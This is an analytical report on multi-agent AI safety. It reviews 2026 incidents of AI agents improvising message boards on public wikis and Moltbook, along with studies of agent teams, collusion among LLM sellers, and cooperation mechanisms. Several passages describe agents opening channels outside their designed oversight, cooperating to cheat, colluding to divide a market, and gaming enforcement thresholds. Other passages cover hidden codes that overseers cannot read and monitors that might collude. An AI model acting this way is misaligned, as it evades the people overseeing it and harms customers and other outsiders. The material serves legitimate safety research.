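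Early evidence about who ran the agents was circumstantial. About half of the accounts had names that seemed to refer to OpenAI, and ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that 98.5% of agent edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other companies, and an agent can give itself any name. OpenAI did not confirm the connection at first, but CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard* reports that it later acknowledged its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards.

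Volunteers have linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki and that nobody has traced most of the new sites to a company. It also reports that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation. The researchers told Fortune (2026) that they believe the agents on these sites were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

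We also don't know how many agents took part. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, and Ars Technica reports 18,000 posts under 3,700 names. The number of names isn't a count of agents, because an agent can use several names or pick one that others also use.

It is also unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Willison suggests, without confirmation, that OpenAI may have been training the model at the time, and that this training may have taught later agents where to look. Alternatively, copies of one model may think of the same site when they look for a place to write, just as they often give the same answer in a matching game. If either explanation is right, the choice of site came partly from the model itself, and new agents might still go to the wiki even if an operator removed every mention of it from their contexts.

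We also can't tell from cases like this how often agents use such boards. The researchers found the wiki because it was public and the agents had left visible text. Agents that only read one another's traces, or that wrote somewhere private, would have been much harder to find. Reuters reports a warning that all estimates of the activity are incomplete. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many agents with the same tools and tasks never left a note.

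### Moltbook

Some boards are built for agents rather than improvised by them. Gizmodo's *AI Agents Have Their Own Social Network Now* describes Moltbook, a public social network similar to Reddit where AI agents post and people can watch. It went viral in February 2026. The Indian Express reports that its most popular threads cover technical subjects such as software bugs, context windows and permissions. A summary by PulseAugur describes a research dataset of over 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments, including passwords and access keys that agents had published.

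Moltbook is poor evidence of what agents do on their own, because readers can't tell who is behind a post. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* argues that there are too many comments, arriving too quickly, for people to have written them all, but warns that a person may have initiated any particularly interesting post. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that one operator can also run many agents. What looks like agreement among independent agents may therefore be the work of one person.

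A Qwen2.5-14B model became significantly less truthful after researchers trained it on Moltbook posts, but its truthfulness fell by a comparable amount when they trained it on a similar amount of Reddit text instead. Without the Reddit comparison, the drop might have been attributed to reading what other agents wrote.

The Indian Express describes an online chatroom with much narrower access, in which 14 agents talked for 30 minutes while their owners were at dinner. The organiser, Dorothy Chang, prohibited links and allowed agents to share only information that their owners had approved. Everybody also knew whose agents were present. One guest said that the agents hadn't achieved anything.

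### A society of research agents

In a much larger project, 936 agents also used shared discussions as they carried out scientific research over 12 weeks. Times Higher Education reports that people ran the laboratories and chose broad themes, while the agents picked hypotheses, designed studies and analysed the results. Each agent typically led one study and exchanged criticism, scripts and protocols with others. The agents published 936 studies and sent 9,500 messages in 229 chatrooms they had created.

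That is only about ten messages per agent in three months, while agents on the July board averaged nearly 60 messages and files each in five days. The research agents may have needed less from one another because each was working on its own study, whereas the agents on the board were trying to solve a common problem.

The research agents often publicly corrected their own claims before publication. One immediately posted a correction to its main result because it thought the error should be shared. A public correction helps even agents that have never interacted with its author, as long as they see it before they use the wrong result.

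The project's 40-plus authors compared the agents' studies with recent human-written preprints in a blind evaluation. The agents' work scored higher on rigour and clarity, and the human work scored higher on novelty and significance. A genuinely new method, concept or problem setting appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies.

But this comparison is between agents and people, so it doesn't measure the effect of the chatrooms. The same agents might have been just as rigorous without them. They might also have been more original, if reading one another's work led them towards the same topics. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Copies of a model could converge like this without communicating, so testing whether sharing contributed would require a comparison group of agents working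 separately.

The paper concludes that interaction among agents was not enough to ensure rigour. Agents that evaluated only the text of a manuscript often missed errors in the experimental code. In the final week, one laboratory started its own journal, where running the code with the data caught flaws that text-only review had missed. More discussion of a manuscript might not have revealed those flaws, because the reviewers needed the files behind it.

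## Rules for each agent compared with a structure for the group

Letting reviewers run the code, as the research agents' journal did, changes how a group works without changing its members. Some researchers argue that developers should focus on such changes and worry less about each agent's conduct.

1. Good conduct by each agent alone doesn't guarantee good conduct by the group.
2. With the agents fixed, changing the structure changes the outcome.
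3. With the structure fixed, changing the agents matters little.
4. So safety effort belongs in the structure.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* that safety depends mainly on which agents read which others, in what order, and how the system combines their outputs. In their view, a model's size and alignment change the strength of these effects but not their type.

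Besides information structure, "structure" in this argument can include who has the final say, who is responsible for what, and who pays a fine. Fines change the players' payoffs, which Bergemann and Morris count as part of the basic game, separate from the information structure. Evidence that structure matters is therefore not always evidence that information structure matters.

### Nine agents and one sepsis detector

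*Aligning AI Teams* compares a single agent with a team of nine that run on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs \$4,000 and discharging one costs \$500, but a patient with untreated sepsis dies. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of at most \$1,000 per patient.

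No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them and nobody else would already cost \$1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which goal to favour, so the test measures their priorities more than their skill.

In the team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. All nine agents could read the same files and run the program, but they couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 points for the other four models. So an operator can't predict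 how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency not to act in an emergency when others who could act are present. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Among runs that were alike in these three behaviours, the difference was 4 points and not statistically significant.

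This is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. Something else could have made the agents in one run more concerned about patients, and that concern could have led them both to test the program and to write a more cautious one. On the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap.

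### One agent in charge of safety

The researchers then tested changes meant to repair the team. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models, and how much of that gain the three behaviours account for.

| Change to the team | Gain, percentage points | Explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
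| Shared safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. The safety document, which every coder received, was the manager's statement of what the whole system had to achieve. Using both was the most reliable repair on both tasks, although an 8-point gap remained for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

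Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't close the gap on the sepsis task either. Much the same instruction worked when the manager gave it to one agent but failed when all eight received it, which makes this the most useful comparison for the argument about structure.

This evidence supports the idea that structure matters, but not specifically that information does. The coders could already run the complete program and see its results, but they lacked a reason to look. The safety document changed what they read, and it seems to have made their own parts of the program more cautious without leading them to test the whole program.

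The researchers also had teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single agent. For most of the other models, the difference between teams and a single agent was smaller. All the models in these experiments were Claude models, so the results may not hold for others.

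### Four roles in 24 orders

Bajaj and colleagues kept the agents' instructions fixed and changed only the order in which they spoke. A regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, all running on the same model, considered 5,760 invented loan applications. Each read what the earlier ones had written, and the last made the decision. The researchers tried all 24 possible orders.

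With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the approval rate ranged from 67% to over 95% depending on the speaking order. With a 70-billion-parameter version, it varied by 14 percentage points. The same passage also gives ranges of 59 points for small models and more than 21 for large ones, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Approvals were lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did.

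Reordering the agents changes what each one reads, and often which agent goes last and makes the decision. Keeping the same agent last and reordering the other three would show how much of the effect comes from what the agents read.

Bajaj and colleagues attribute the effect partly to information cascades, in which each agent defers to those before it. Agents running on the largest models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while agents running on small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. A range of 14 points means that the outcome depended on the order for at least 14% of applications. Deference could explain those cases. In many of the others, the agents may have agreed because each would have reached the same decision alone.

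In another version, the four agents decided separately and a judge combined their answers. This necessarily removed the effect of order, because the agents no longer read one another's answers. But the small model approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those from people with poor credit. The 70-billion-parameter model approved 75% of applicants with poor credit and 90% of those with good credit.

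This result is hard to reconcile with the claim in the position paper's full title that safety and fairness do not depend on model scale or alignment. Bajaj and colleagues themselves blame the small model's limited capacity for the failure. Their experiment also doesn't compare well-aligned models with badly aligned ones, so it can't show that alignment makes little difference.

### Different agents in the same structure

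Earlier experiments strongly suggest that changing the structure can change the outcome. GPT-6 Astra pairs succeeded only with a common store, a longer history made GPT-OSS-20B agents less cooperative, and observation lowered payoffs in the public-goods game of the six-game experiment.

The premise that changing the agents matters little is much weaker. With the same store and prompts, agents built on some models used one another's results in every run, while agents built on others never did. Fine-tuning alone restored Mistral-7B's cooperation while 80 rounds of history were still visible. On the sepsis task, the same team structure did great harm with Mythos Preview and almost none with Sonnet 4.6.

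Even the weaker claim that structure usually matters more than the agents do depends on which structures and agents one compares. Someone who compares a private store with a common one, using only GPT-6 Astra, will conclude that structure is decisive, but trying nine models on the common store will lead them to conclude that the model is.

### A written rule and an enforced one

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) directly compared a rule for each agent with an enforced structure for the group. Two language-model sellers offered the same two products and chose how much of each to produce. Each product's price fell as the sellers produced more of it, an arrangement economists call Cournot competition.

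Suppose two sellers can each make the same two products, and the price of each product is 100 minus half its total supply. One product costs the first seller 40 per unit and the other costs it 50, while the second seller's costs are reversed. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each seller makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about 1,444. If each seller leaves its more expensive product to its rival, it makes 60 units of its cheaper one and earns 1,800, and customers pay 70 per unit instead of about 63.

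Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested three conditions on six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first, the sellers had instructions to maximise long-run profit and no rule against collusion. In another, each prompt also included a ban on colluding, dividing the market and restricting output, and a warning that decisions might be monitored.

In the last condition, a program tracked the sellers' quantities and market shares. It responded to signs of collusion with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension from the market. Each round, both sellers read a notice with both sellers' statuses and advice on how to return to good standing. The researchers rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more the sellers specialised and dominated a product than they would at the Nash equilibrium.

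| Condition, 90 runs each | Average collusion rating | Runs with severe collusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written rule | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced public rules | 1.82 | 5.6% |

In this experiment, changing the agents made little difference. The six pairings had average ratings between 1.53 and 2.07 under enforcement, and every pairing averaged at least 2.40 in each of the other two conditions.

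The written rule is a weak stand-in for rule-based alignment, though, because the researchers only put it in the prompt and did not train any model to avoid collusion. The rule's effect also seems to have depended on the model. It lowered the rating of Grok-4 Fast pairs from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised the rating of GPT-5 Mini pairs from 2.93 to 3.60, with 15 runs for each figure.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for moving safety guarantees from training to institutions that operate while the agents run. Yet they also call prompts and safety fine-tuning crucial. They would keep the rules for each agent and add a structure for the group, which is more modest than replacing the rules.

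### How much was information and how much was penalties

In the enforced condition, notices gave the sellers more information and fines changed their payoffs at the same time.

In theory, the fines could have been enough. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that a sanction deters collusion if

$$pS\ \ge\ \Delta\pi,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, $S$ is the expected loss from it, and $\Delta\pi$ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example above, $\Delta\pi$ is about 356 per round. The lowest fine takes 35% of 1,800, or 630, so it deters a seller that expects to pay it in at least 57% of rounds. A fine of 100% needs a probability of only 20%. But a seller has to know about the fines, or work them out from its falling profits, before they can deter it.

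The enforcement record suggests that announcing oversight wasn't enough. The program imposed at least one sanction in 81 of the 90 runs, and 427 fines in total. Garra's pricing experiment also suggests that penalties matter, since charging sellers damages brought prices close to the Nash level even though sellers could still see their rival's prices.

The notices may still have had an effect apart from the fines. They included an instruction to diversify across products, which directly lowers the collusion rating. The written rule had also forbidden specialising, but it didn't include a seller's review status or the number of good rounds needed to recover. Separating the effects would require one group that received notices without fines and another that paid fines without notices.

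It is also unclear how much customers gained. The sellers' total profit fell by 16% under enforcement, but the fines could account for some of the drop.

### Four mechanisms and one theorem

An enforcer that imposes fines is only one way to change a game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own payoffs.

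- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and can see what happened in earlier rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see a new partner's past behaviour.
- **Mediation:** players may let a third party choose for them, and they know in advance how it will choose.
- **Contracts:** players may agree to pay one another depending on what each of them does.

Mediation and contracts can solve even a one-round prisoner's dilemma. In the payoffs used earlier, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose a mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 3 and acting alone earns at most 1. If the other player doesn't delegate, delegating has the same result as defecting,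 which is the best move available. So delegating is always at least as good as acting alone.

A contract could instead require anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 3. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0. Once both players have signed, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

Tewolde and colleagues prove a general result. Let $s^*$ be a Nash equilibrium of a game, and let $a$ be a combination of actions that every player prefers:

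$$u_i(a)>u_i(s^*)\quad\text{for every player } i.$$

Then each mechanism has an equilibrium in which the players receive the payoffs from $a$. For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough. The equilibrium is subgame perfect, meaning the players' strategies remain best responses to one another from every point the game could reach. This rules out threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out.

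The proof uses strategies like grim trigger, in which everybody plays $a$ until somebody deviates, and then everybody switches to $s^*$. Because $s^*$ is an equilibrium, nobody gains by refusing to take part in the punishment.

For reputation, this full result requires players to see their partner's history and the histories of that partner's earlier partners. Without those, a player can't tell a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection, and the theorem guarantees only a Nash equilibrium. The same weaker guarantee applies when players see only a limited number of past rounds, as they did in the experiments. The theorem also doesn't rule out bad equilibria. In the social dilemmas that Tewolde and colleagues studied, everyone defecting is still an equilibrium under all four mechanisms.

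### Six models under each mechanism

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether language models reach the good equilibria by having six models play four social dilemmas against one another. They instructed each agent to maximise its own points. Under mediation and contracts, the agents proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them. Under repetition and reputation, the agents saw three past rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

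In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. A model can score above 1 under contracts because others may pay it. The last column shows the results of a simulation where models that earn more become more common.

| Mechanism | Average | Lowest model | Highest model | After selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
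| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, partner only | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.40 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

These figures suggest that structure matters more than the choice of model. Across the 36 averages for six models under six conditions, the mechanism accounts for about three quarters of the variation, the model for 7%, and combinations of the two for the remaining 17%. But this calculation understates the models' importance, because each score is a model's average against the same set of opponents, which makes the models look more alike than they would if each played only copies of itself.

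The selection results show how much the agents can matter. The average under repetition rises from 0.59 to 0.99 when the simulation changes only the mix of models. Without a mechanism, the same selection process drives out GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. A good structure therefore rewards cooperative agents, and it works far better once they are present.

The ranking is stronger evidence that structure in general helps cooperation than that information does. The two best mechanisms change what players can do or what they earn. Reputation, which relies on information about strangers, did worst. Adding more of that information seems to have lowered the score further, although the difference between the two versions is within the margin of error. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts make the new incentives explicit, while a reputation is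 a history that an agent has to interpret. He also cautions that the study tested one or two versions of each mechanism, and that others could rank differently.

Tewolde's reason to work on structure is that the operator of a platform where agents from many companies interact usually can't retrain them or rewrite their instructions, but can decide what they see and which agreements the platform will enforce. This is a better reason than the premise that agents matter little. Structure may be the only thing such an operator can change, while a company that builds all its own agents can change the agents too.

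### Delegating to agents that must work together

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) offers a theory of what rules and structure can each contribute. In a delegation game, several principals each delegate to one agent, and the agents affect one another's results.

In one example, two self-driving cars can each take the motorway or a road along the beach. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road is worth 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion reduces its value to each car by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road.

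| | Second car: motorway | Second car: beach road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First car: motorway | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| First car: beach road | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and the average is 3, although it would be 4 if they split up. The passengers lose out even if each car pursues exactly what its passenger wants and never makes a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this loss can be almost as large as the whole range of possible welfare. For example, suppose a prisoner's dilemma gives each player 100 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 101 and the other gets 0. Two perfectly obedient agents will both defect, so each principal gets 1 point instead of 100.

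This proves the premise that good conduct by each agent isn't enough, at least if good conduct means doing what one's own principal wants. Sourbut and colleagues split the problem into four measures:

- **Individual alignment** is how closely an agent's preferences match its principal's.
- **Individual capability** is how well an agent pursues its own preferences, given what the others do.
- **Collective alignment** is how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, which is close to what this report calls incentive match.
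- **Collective capability** is how much of the possible gain from working together the agents achieve.

The two cars have a collective capability of 0 if they both take the motorway and 1 if they always split up. If they split up half the time, their average is 3.5 and they score 0.5. Better information, such as a signal directing one car to the beach road, could raise this score if that car is willing to follow it. Sourbut and colleagues also list commitments, norms and institutions as possible sources of collective capability.

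They then prove a limit on how much welfare the principals can lose. If every agent plays perfectly and gives its preferences the same relative weight as its principal does, the limit simplifies to

$$\text{loss}\ \le\ A\,(1-\text{individual alignment})\;+\;B\,(1-\text{collective capability}),$$

where all agents are equally aligned with their principals, $A$ depends on how strong the principals' preferences are, and $B$ on how much the agents could gain by cooperating. Improving the structure can shrink only the second term. If the agents want the wrong things, the first term remains however well they work together. A passenger who would rather take the beach road gains nothing from two cars that coordinate perfectly to put her on the motorway.

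It therefore doesn't follow that safety effort belongs in the structure. Sourbut and colleagues show that any of the four measures can change while the others stay the same, so progress on one doesn't bring progress on the rest. In their simulations of small random games, alignment affected the principals' welfare more than capability did. They attribute this to coordination being easy in small games. The result may differ in larger groups, and the simulations didn't involve language models.

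### Channels that nobody designed

Anyone who relies on structure also has to make sure that the agents stay within it. After OpenAI's agents set up their message board in July 2026, they no longer had the information structure that OpenAI had designed.

Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that agents might develop codes in their ordinary messages that an overseer can't read, perhaps at first only to save words. They propose looking for unusual word frequencies and for phrases that only some of the agents use, but they offer no experiments, so it is unclear how well this would work. Some channels are also impossible to close. The Cournot sellers couldn't send messages, but each could signal its intentions through the quantities it produced.

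A designer can close each channel they find and watch for more. But how many appear depends on the agents, since some models look for traces of other agents and some never do. Training agents not to get around restrictions would therefore protect the structure as well as improve each agent's conduct.

### Who chooses and runs the structure

The argument also depends on the designer knowing which structure is safe. Bajaj and colleagues found no arrangement that was safe in every respect, since speaking in sequence and voting separately failed in different ways. They recommend testing a system under many arrangements before deployment, which would at least show the designer how much the choice of arrangement matters.

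The rules also need overseers to enforce them. If three overseers each miss 10% of violations independently, only 0.1% go undetected, but if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, 10% do. Bisconti and colleagues warn that overseers built on the same kind of model as the agents may share the agents' biases, or even collude. They recommend using different kinds of oversight with separate authority.

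Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using a fixed program to detect collusion, but agents can learn to stay just inside fixed limits. To escape the program's penalties, a seller had to bring market concentration, measured as the sum of the two sellers' squared market shares, down to 0.65. A seller with 77% of a product's sales would pass this test. The program also checked how far each seller specialised, which makes the concentration limit harder to exploit. The researchers call for tests against sellers that try to game the thresholds.

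### Coordination against outsiders

A structure that helps agents cooperate can also help them collude. The four-mechanism theorem applies whenever every player prefers some outcome to a Nash equilibrium, regardless of how that outcome affects people outside the game. In the Cournot example, both sellers prefer dividing the market to playing the equilibrium. If they choose from a finite list of quantities, the theorem guarantees that a contract, a mediator or enough repetition can sustain their cartel.

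Tewolde recognises this danger and argues that tests of cooperation should measure who benefits and who loses. The agents on the July board, for example, cooperated in order to cheat.

A designer can make the structure protect outsiders' interests. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this for customers by fining sellers that divided the market. But their enforcement program would work just as well for a cartel, which could set it to fine any seller that made both products.
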